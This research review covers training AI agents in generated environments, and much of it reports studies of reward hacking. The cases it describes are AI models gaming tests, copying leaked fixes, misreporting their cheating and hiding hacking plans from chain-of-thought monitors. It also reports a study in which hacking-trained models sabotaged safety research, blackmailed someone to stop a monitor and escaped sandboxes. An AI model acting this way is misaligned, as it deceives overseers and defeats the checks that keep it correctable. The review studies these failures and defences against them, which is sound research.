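Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, while a commercial copy cost $20,000 at about the same time. The two products are hardly equal, though, since 39 of the 136 generated sites never worked properly, often because the coding agent had left out the script that starts the server. Four graduate students audited a small sample and could carry out 90% of the tasks, but the grader was right in only 76% of cases. Its errors usually occurred because a reset had filled the database with new random entries, so the expected answer no longer matched. Rerunning the answer program fixes this error.

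Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 sites, none of them in the test sets. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark with five websites, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. Both still scored far below GPT-4o, which reached 31.5%. Scores generally rose with the number of training sites, so adding copies of sites helped even when the copies were flawed.

### Rules compiled into a database

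Much office work consists of applying rules, few of which are visible in a copied web page. LOGIGEN (Zeng et al.) starts from the rules and uses three language-model agents to build different parts of the environment.

The first, called the Architect, expands a short description of a business into a full policy document and turns it into a database. The rules become triggers, small programs that the database runs whenever someone tries to change a record. If a policy forbids refunds after 30 days, a trigger rejects a late refund and returns an error that names the rule. Other triggers make the updates that follow a permitted change, such as reducing the stock after a sale. A separate model checks each stage against the policy, and the code has to run before work continues.

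The Set Designer then fills the database with records close to the limits. For example, a course that takes N students starts with N − 1 enrolled, so the next enrolment succeeds and the one after it fails. The Set Designer also adds tempting wrong options and customers whose requests conflict with the rules.

The Explorer produces the task itself. One model plays a client who wants something, another plays a consultant who tries to arrange it, and the database accepts or rejects each step. The database's final state becomes the target. The system then rewrites the conversation as a description of what the client wanted, leaving out the steps used to reach that state.

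Every task made this way is feasible, since the consultant has already reached the target. The method cannot guarantee that the target is the only good outcome, or that the triggers match the policy's intended meaning. If the Architect misreads a rule, the database will consistently enforce the wrong rule.

The pipeline produced more than 2,000 environments and 20,000 tasks in eight fields, including retail, travel and health care. Zeng and colleagues tested the trained models on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that also grades the final state of a database. Qwen3-32B scored 40.7% before training. Fine-tuning on 20,000 successful attempts by the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its score to 77.5%. A separate version, trained on 3,000 such attempts and then with reinforcement learning, reached 79.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, both methods reached about 72%.

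Nearly all of the gain therefore came from imitating the checked work of a stronger model, which itself scored 80.4%. Reinforcement learning made up for having only a seventh as many examples. But the benchmark covers retail, airline and telecom support, which all resemble fields in the training data, and the same model played the customer in training and in the test. The result therefore shows only that training in these environments helps with similar jobs.

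### Problem generators that adjust their difficulty

A fixed set of tasks becomes easier as the model improves, until the model no longer learns from it. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) avoid this with programs that generate new problems at any chosen difficulty. They wrote 400 of these programs by hand, after leading models struggled to produce clear instructions and dependable checkers. The problems are puzzles and calculations that the model answers in writing, without tools, so they are simpler than agent tasks.

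One generator produces lists of numbers for the model to sort, with longer lists at higher levels. The checker can run a sorting program, which the model is not allowed to do. For calculus, the generator picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original from the derivative, so the checker never has to solve an integral.

Each generator keeps its own range of levels, from ℓ to h, and draws problems evenly from it. Both ends start at zero. Once the model has made enough attempts at level h, h goes up by one if at least 90% of them were correct. The range has a maximum width, so ℓ eventually rises too. With a maximum width of four, a model that reaches level 10 practises on levels 7 to 10.

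Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges. On sorting, a model trained only on levels 0 and 1 soon solved every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to be useful. They also varied the number of generators from 1 to 256 and tested each model on 50 others not used in training. All four models they tried did better with more generators. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from variety.

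The main experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the second version of ProRL. The model had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU hours of training on problems from the 400 generators raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 hours on the original problems. This is good evidence that new kinds of problems can restart improvement in a stalled model, although a model this small has more room to improve than a large one.

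### Scale in 2026

By mid-2026, developers were training on many environments at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, lists 21 environments and 37 datasets, ranging from mathematical proofs to work on the command line. The training took about 1.2 million attempts. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA combined office work, software engineering, web search and many other subjects in a single stage of reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each task. NVIDIA says its additions to the training data include a million new tasks and 15 new environments. Open collections have also grown. Prime Intellect, which hosts such training, lists more than 2,500 environments.

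These environments had many incompatible interfaces, which made them hard to reuse. OpenEnv, an open-source project, offers a common interface. The training program calls "reset" to start an attempt, "step" to carry out an action and receive the result, and "state" to look up the attempt's current state.

The number of environments is a poor measure of their quality, because a list-sorting puzzle and a simulated company each count as one. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many website copies are carelessly coded with AI, buggy, and useless for training.

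Developers also design some environments around a particular benchmark. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a finance environment to train the skills that an outside benchmark measures, and gave the agent the same tools in training and evaluation. This is a sensible way to improve at financial research, but a higher score on that benchmark would not show that the agent had learned anything more general.

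### Does the training transfer?

A stricter test is to train a model in one environment and measure its performance in others. Three studies from 2026 did this with tasks that resemble office work.

Corecraft is a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. Experts wrote criteria for each task, a model judged the agent's final response against them, and the reward was the share of criteria met. In one task, the agent must find every November order for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results. GPT-5.2 received ten orders, reaching back only to November 18, and treated them as the full list.

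In August 2026 the same company, Surge AI, published a second study with more varied tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) used 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and browsers, but no software engineering. Programs graded the final state. The model being trained, Qwen3.5-122B, rarely solved these tasks at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, before applying reinforcement learning.

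The third study, from October 2026, produced the investment briefing. It fine-tuned models on 16,665 attempts by GLM 5.3, one per task, and used no reinforcement learning.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | 150 unseen Corecraft tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Corecraft | τ²-Bench, retail section | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Corecraft | Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |
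| Corecraft | BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| 363 office-type tasks | 40 unseen tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| 363 office-type tasks | Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| 363 office-type tasks | τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| 363 office-type tasks | BFCL, version 4 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| 363 office-type tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| 363 office-type tasks | Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |
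| 16,665 work tasks (27B model) | GDPval, professional documents | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| 16,665 work tasks (27B model) | APEX-Agents, office work with tools | 25.7 | 29.9 |
| 16,665 work tasks (27B model) | WildClawBench, long tasks with many files | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| 16,665 work tasks (27B model) | Claw-Eval, tool use in repeated trials | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| 16,665 work tasks (27B model) | Agents' Last Exam | 32.7 | 33.9 |

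Scores rose on every outside test. The two Surge AI studies also tested unseen tasks of the kind used in training, and the gains on outside tests were smaller than the gains on those tasks, usually by half or more.

The improvement on software is the most surprising, since none of the 363 tasks involved software. To explain it, Mehta and colleagues examined the agent's behavior on 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The agent ran a formal test in 37.5% of its attempts before training and in 73.3% afterwards. The average number of lines it added also fell, from 416 to 112. The habit of checking its work could well carry over from spreadsheets to code. But the researchers trained only once and didn't separate the effects of the 3,000 borrowed attempts and reinforcement learning, so the habit may have come from Kimi K2.6. The reward also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing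 normally, which could raise scores on any benchmark where the original model tended to give up.

Some of the tests resembled the training tasks. The 363 tasks were inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, and Toolathlon showed the largest outside gain. For Corecraft, the retail customer service test is close to the training job. Its Toolathlon result is more convincing because those tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The agent solved 19 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It did poorly on system monitoring (13%) and on the note-taking program Notion (8%), solving none of those nine tasks consistently. Mehta and colleagues give no earlier scores for these groups, so training may have helped a little or not at all.

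In the October study, the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. The headline result is for a base model that had never been trained to act as an agent, which rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval. The 27-billion-parameter model in the table had already had such training and gained three points. The smaller gain is the relevant one for developers who already have a capable agent.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* also found that a model partly learns the software through which it reaches its tools. This software, called a harness, sets the format of commands and results. The researchers trained one model on 8,000 attempts recorded in the harness Claude Code and another on 8,000 recorded in OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On WildClawBench, run in OpenClaw, the second model led by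 6.2 points. In a harness new to both, the second model led by 2.7 points. Differences this large match many of the gains in the table. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with a variety of harnesses for this reason.

Repeated training on the same tasks doesn't help for long. In the August study, performance stopped improving and then fell as training continued into a second and third pass through the 363 tasks. This fits the finding from work on problem generators that the variety of tasks matters more than their number.

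Together, the studies make it likely that training on realistic jobs somewhat improves an agent's performance on other tasks too, but they don't establish why. The Corecraft paper credits realism and expert-written criteria, but it includes no comparison with an environment that lacks them, and Surge AI sells environments to AI developers. None of the three studies includes a control with random rewards or one with the same amount of training on cheaper tasks.

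### Work without a clean check

Much valuable work can't be checked as cleanly as by comparing databases. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in software, many solutions pass the tests but some make much better design choices. The problem is worse for essays and research reports. In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues left such work for the future, partly because no program can score it and partly because it's unclear how to make a creative-writing task slightly harder.

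Developers mainly grade quality by breaking it into small factual statements. For example, a Corecraft criterion might require the response to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A model can judge this more reliably than it can judge whether the response was good. The approach covers quite a lot, but only what an expert thought to write down. It also moves much of the grading from programs to models. In the investment task, models judge almost two-thirds of the criteria.

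Graders can judge whether the recommendation follows from the data, but not whether the committee should have taken the advice, because that depends on share prices over the following years, which they don't have.

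## Agents game the checks (from March 2025)

A program that checks an agent's work can check only for signs that the work was done. For example, the tests for the kernS bug check that certain commands return certain results. The sympy developers wanted a correct repair, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing hidden tests only approximates one. An agent that passes some other way gets the same score, so training reinforces reward hacking just as it would a real repair.

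### How optimisation finds the gap

Winning under the rules of chess was all anyone wanted from AlphaZero, so it had no such gap to find. Most other scores stand in for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects older examples. A program steering a boat in a racing game circled, collecting bonus points, and never finished the race. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which looked like a grab to the human judge. A model trained to spot pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients.

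Nobody has to intend any of this, and the trick can be very rare at first. Suppose a model attempts some hard tasks honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. In the other 1%, it uses a shortcut that always passes the check. Out of 1,000 attempts, 99 honest ones and 10 shortcuts pass. If the model then learns to imitate its successes, as in STaR, shortcuts will make up 10 in 109 of its attempts, or 9%. If honest attempts still succeed 10% of the time, their share will reach 50% after a second round and 91% after a third.

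Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the ratio of the shortcut's success rate to that of honest attempts, which here is ten. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, the odds would only double. If the task were impossible, every success would be a shortcut, and one round would be enough for shortcuts to take over. GRPO updates the model more gradually, but it also gives a shortcut the same advantage as an honest success in the same group. The risk of teaching shortcuts is therefore greatest on hard and broken tasks.

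Models can also learn to game other kinds of grader. A model can win high scores from a judge by flattering it, and a model that writes tasks can game the reward it gets for them.

### Kinds of gaming in coding environments

*One to More, More to One* (2026), a training recipe for software agents, separates two kinds of gaming. In verifier exploitation, the agent interferes with the check. It may edit or delete tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or make the test run stop early and report success. In solution leakage, the agent finds the finished answer somewhere without interfering with the check.

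Leakage is a particular problem for tasks built from old bugs, because somebody has already fixed the bugs. The training report *Maco-RL* (2026) describes three places where its models found existing solutions. On one task from Django, a Python web framework, the model looked up the fix in the project's history. On others, it copied the missing function from leftover build files or a second copy of the source code.

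What counts as cheating isn't always clear, since programmers look things up all the time. In one set of tests, agents assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. The answers weren't there, but the evaluators still counted this as reward hacking.

### First reports from OpenAI and METR

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, their models had openly planned hacks in their chains of thought. In one passage that Rogero reprints, a model considers making a verification function approve everything, and another passage ends with "Let's hack." A second model could read this reasoning and flag the hacks. But when the second model's verdict became part of the reward, the model in training could learn to conceal its reasoning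 and keep hacking.

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast numerical code. o3 submitted a program that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the true running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

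METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, RE-Bench, where o3 eventually hacked in every run of one task. The RE-Bench tasks were harder and let the model see the whole scoring program.

METR also tried asking the model to behave. It ran one task 20 times with each of several additions to the prompt and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack:

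| Addition to the prompt | Planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs, so none of the requests had a measurable effect. The human experts who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

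### Anthropic's study of November 2025

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to fake test results. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing it, and the models began giving harmful and deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect.

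They started from a base model and taught it about a few shortcuts that make a test program report success whatever the answer. In one version, they continued its training on synthetic documents that described the shortcuts, and in the other, they described them in the prompt. Then they applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs, which they chose because the shortcuts worked there.

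The model learned to game the checks, and at about the same point in training it got worse on six tests of unrelated behaviour. In about half its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When it worked as a coding agent on safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with malicious users. In invented office scenarios, it could frame a colleague for misconduct or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

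Ordinary safety training, based on human ratings of chat responses, restored good behaviour in chats but not in agent tasks. This made the model harder to assess, because a tester who only chatted with it would have seen nothing wrong. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the hacking in the first place
- giving the model safety training on a wider range of situations
- telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed

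The third, called inoculation prompting, uses a sentence in the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable and changes nothing else. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

### Why permission might work

One explanation is that human writing links cheating with dishonesty and ill will, so a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may become more like the kind of character who cheats. If the prompt allows the shortcut, taking it is obedience and doesn't teach the model a bad character. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more mechanical effect, in which training ties the behaviour to an unusual prompt, so nothing triggers it in normal use, where that prompt is absent.

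There is evidence for both. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on examples that all contained hacks. When the training prompt gave permission to hack, the model later hacked less and solved more problems than when it didn't. With two of the four wordings, it solved more problems than the original model, presumably because the examples still taught it correct program syntax. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the meaning of the instruction matters. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt during training.

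In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a developer could grant the permission in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

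A single sentence in the prompt therefore worked where fine-tuning on 56,000 documents failed. Jose and Stastny think that fine-tuning of this size can create a new association but can't override one as deep as the link between cheating and bad character. To support this, they used other documents to link hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, and this new link did carry over into later training. So a model's stated opinion of hacking doesn't reliably predict how hacking will change it.

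According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic used permission in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But permission only partly protects against reward hacking itself, and a model that spends its training taking shortcuts isn't learning to repair software. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can leave hidden misalignment that appears only in response to particular cues. In one experiment, misaligned behaviour appeared in response to sentences phrased like the permission, even when they meant the opposite.

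### Objections and replications

One objection to Anthropic's study is that the researchers told the model how to cheat. They replied that ordinary training text already discusses such tricks, and that more capable models could find them unaided. A second objection is that the synthetic documents might have caused the misalignment. But in Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone didn't worsen the model's scores, and the version with hints in the prompt used no documents. A third objection, that the researchers picked the environments for their flaws, is correct. The study shows what unchecked hacking can lead to, but doesn't estimate how often it happens in normal training.

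Replications in 2026 gave mixed results. Jose and Stastny built their own environment from 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Their prompt described two shortcuts. Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned, and both changes happened at the same time. When the prompt permitted hacking, the models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never had. Training in a version without the loopholes also prevented the increase in misalignment. They used one model and one environment, with five runs for each condition.

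They also note that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no measurable benefit from permission. The team trained four open models, which readily learned to hack when the prompt described the shortcuts. Broad misalignment appeared in only some runs, mostly in scenarios about disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. For two of the four models, the synthetic documents alone worsened the scores, which weakens Anthropic's reply to the second objection.

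Another group gave its models no hints or documents and let them discover many kinds of hacks. The open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b came to hack habitually, including in some new environments, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment. These models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when fine-tuned on bad examples. The group suspects that the hacking models had learned a set of tricks and not a general disposition, although longer training might have changed the result.

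Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on the same question. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and get around safety monitoring to cheat. It had done nothing comparable before this training. However, the model appeared well behaved when there was no grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sabotage of research.

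This looks more like an agent that will do almost anything for a high score than one that is generally malicious. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, which means that a model predicts what its grader rewards and acts on that prediction. OpenAI says that checkpoints of several leading models reason about their graders without being prompted to. Reward-seeking seems more likely than general malice to result from ordinary large-scale training, because it appeared in a wide set of real environments. It is also harder to notice, since the model misbehaves only when there is a score to win.

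### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists the results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

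A cheating rate is the share of runs in which one detection method found cheating in one set of situations, so it doesn't carry over well to other tests. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 again did well, but its rate was 11%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. METR found that the older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. But on two other benchmarks, closing the main loopholes lowered its score by less than a point.

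The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model scores 4% if it always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats in one of every 25 runs in all of them. The first model has a specific fault that a developer could find and fix, while the second could cheat in any scenario. The average doesn't reflect severity either, since copying a known fix and attacking another company's server each count as one case.

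*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes began to hack on harder versions. A benchmark of moderately difficult tasks will therefore understate hacking at the limit of a model's ability, where most of the useful training takes place.

Every measured rate of cheating depends on what the detector catches. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls its figures lower bounds. AISI used a language model to review attempts at cybersecurity tasks and found that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating, whereas OpenAI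 had found plans to cheat stated openly in models' reasoning in March 2025.

AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods probably matter more. Other evidence on this is divided. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of attempts, a training run of 1.2 million attempts (the size NVIDIA reported for Nemotron 3 Super) would produce 9,600 hacks that would be scored as successes unless something caught them. The actual number could be higher or lower, because training environments differ in how many loopholes they have.

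### Protecting the tests

The simplest defence is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never worked in. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the grader takes only the submitted patch and tests it in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's own sandbox don't affect the grade. *AuraForge* (2026), which trains agents to write secure code, adds its security tests only during grading and discards any edits the agent made to files the tests use.

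This should defeat nearly all direct tampering with the tests, as long as the patch itself can't affect the test program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, measured how much tampering remained after its environments had been hardened in several ways. Agents still tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Tampering was therefore no longer associated with success, though it may still have helped, since agents may tamper mainly on tasks they were already likely to fail.

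Hidden tests address a different trick, writing code that fits only the visible examples, because an agent can't copy expected outputs it has never seen. But extra hidden tests seem to add little to the detection of cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to hack and compared several ways of catching the hacks. A model that judged the submissions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests also can't expose a correct repair that the agent copied, because the repair passes them.

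### Removing leaked solutions

Developers first tried to hide only the part of a project's history that contained the fix. *AuraForge* found that this failed because a feature usually develops over many changes by different people, and agents exploited whatever was left. *AuraForge* now deletes the whole history, while *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) removes only the later history.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much such leaks matter. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Cleaning up the history would therefore have stopped only a small part of the copying.

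Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the agents could no longer make legitimate searches.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the repair in 63% of its successes, which accounted for about 55 points of its score, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it looked up on its own. It copied because that was easier, and in training each such success would have rewarded searching rather than repairing software.

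Blocking specific commands is less dependable. When the Qwen team restricted access to GitHub, where most public code is kept, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. *AuraForge* also cites evidence that agents continue to hack after being explicitly told not to.

### Auditing the attempts

Audits can catch hacks that the environment failed to prevent. METR audited the same set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, first by inspecting unusually high scores and then by having a language model read every run. Both methods flagged many runs that contained no hack, so people had to check the results. The first method found three real hacks and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, that overlap suggests about six hacks in total, including one that neither method found. These numbers are tiny, but each method missed hacks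 that the other found, so one detector isn't enough. Looking for high scores also fails on pass-or-fail tasks, where every success gets the same score.

Developers then have to decide what to do with a confirmed hack. The *Beam* report gives it a reward of zero. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) excludes it from training. Excluding hacks matters because even a few gamed attempts kept as training data can teach a model to hack, as *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) shows.

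In GRPO, giving a hack a score of zero penalises it. Suppose two of eight attempts at the kernS task pass and one of them is a hack. If the audit catches the hack and sets its score to zero, its advantage becomes −0.38. If the audit misses it, its advantage is +1.73, the same as the honest repair's. Over many groups, this discourages the hacks that the audit catches and rewards the ones it misses. METR warned in 2025 that penalties of this kind could make hacking harder to detect, and suggested using the detector to find the loophole and then repairing the environment. Leaving the attempt out of its group also avoids the penalty, but the loophole stays open.

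Anthropic has worked mostly on the environments, and its account shows how much work this takes. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as hackable graders and broken tasks. Some bad environments stayed in training after automated monitors flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

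## Models grade their own attempts (from April 2025)

Some tasks, such as solving an open research problem or writing a letter of advice, have no test suite or target database to check an attempt against. Researchers have tried to train models on these tasks by taking the score from the model itself.

### Self-rewarding language models

The forerunner came from Meta and New York University. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write answers and then grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written questions and answers and on 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then ran as follows:

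1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, adding up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the three grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair. If the grades are equal, the researchers drop the question.
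5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that learns from such pairs, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

After two rounds, the model won 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 9.9%, with GPT-4 picking the winners. It also became slightly better at grading, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%, although the researchers had added no new grading examples. They suggest that grading is itself a matter of following instructions, so it improves as the model gets better at following them.

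Part of the gain may have come from longer answers, which tend to get higher grades. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. The researchers' own blind comparison on 50 questions agreed with GPT-4, but people can prefer long answers too. The grades also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the grading instructions. Before any training on grading examples, the model's grades agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one wording and only 26.6% with another, though both used a five-point scale.

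Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other subjects, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. But mathematics problems usually have one short answer, which allows a much simpler scoring method.

### Majority votes

If a model solves the same problem many times, its right answers must agree with each other, while its wrong ones can differ. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 attempts at a problem and takes the most common final answer as a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct. The reward is

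reward of an attempt = 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the attempts. The researchers took the problems, without the answers, from the same benchmark they later used to test the model, hence the term "test-time".

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. This gain overstates how much the model learned from the votes, because random rewards also raise scores in this model family. Llama-3.1-8B improved too, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

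Training can make a model score higher than its original majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. On AMC, another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt score ended more than 20 points above its original majority vote. As the model improves, so do its votes, which supply the labels for the next update.

Surprisingly, training also worked on AIME, even though the first pseudo-labels were right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. A wrong attempt should get a reward of zero, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. They call a correct reward from a wrong pseudo-label a "lucky hit."

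That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are right. Suppose the right answer is 15, and eight attempts give 12, 12, 15 and five different wrong numbers. The vote picks 12. The five other wrong answers correctly get zero, so five of the eight rewards are right. But GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +1.73 and the 15 an advantage of −0.58, so 12 is the only answer that training makes more likely.

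The method also helped less on harder problems, where the model had less prior knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

Several later papers try to make majority voting more reliable. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vote can go wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample of attempts happened to favour an unusual answer. More attempts help only with the second problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards the information in the other answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise tries to rule out bad answers.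 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, because a popular wrong answer otherwise gains votes with every round.

### Confidence as a reward

Voting requires many attempts and answers short enough to tally. The probabilities that the model assigns to each token as it writes provide a signal that takes less compute. Several groups have used these probabilities as a reward, on the assumption that a model's more confident answers are more often correct.

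Some of these rewards use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and the reward is higher when entropy is lower. "Self-certainty" is similar and measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Other rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and either multiply them or average their logarithms.

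Early results with these rewards were encouraging, but each group used its own models and tests. The most thorough comparison is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes some of TTRL's developers. It concludes that rewards based on votes and on confidence share a limit that no adjustment removes.

### Why these rewards sharpen first preferences

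Their argument starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on language models, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the current model. A number β sets how much each bit of movement costs. For a fixed reward, the best possible new model has a known form:

new probability of an attempt = old probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

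With majority voting, the reward is 1 for attempts that give the winning answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the share of attempts that give the winning answer, then

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

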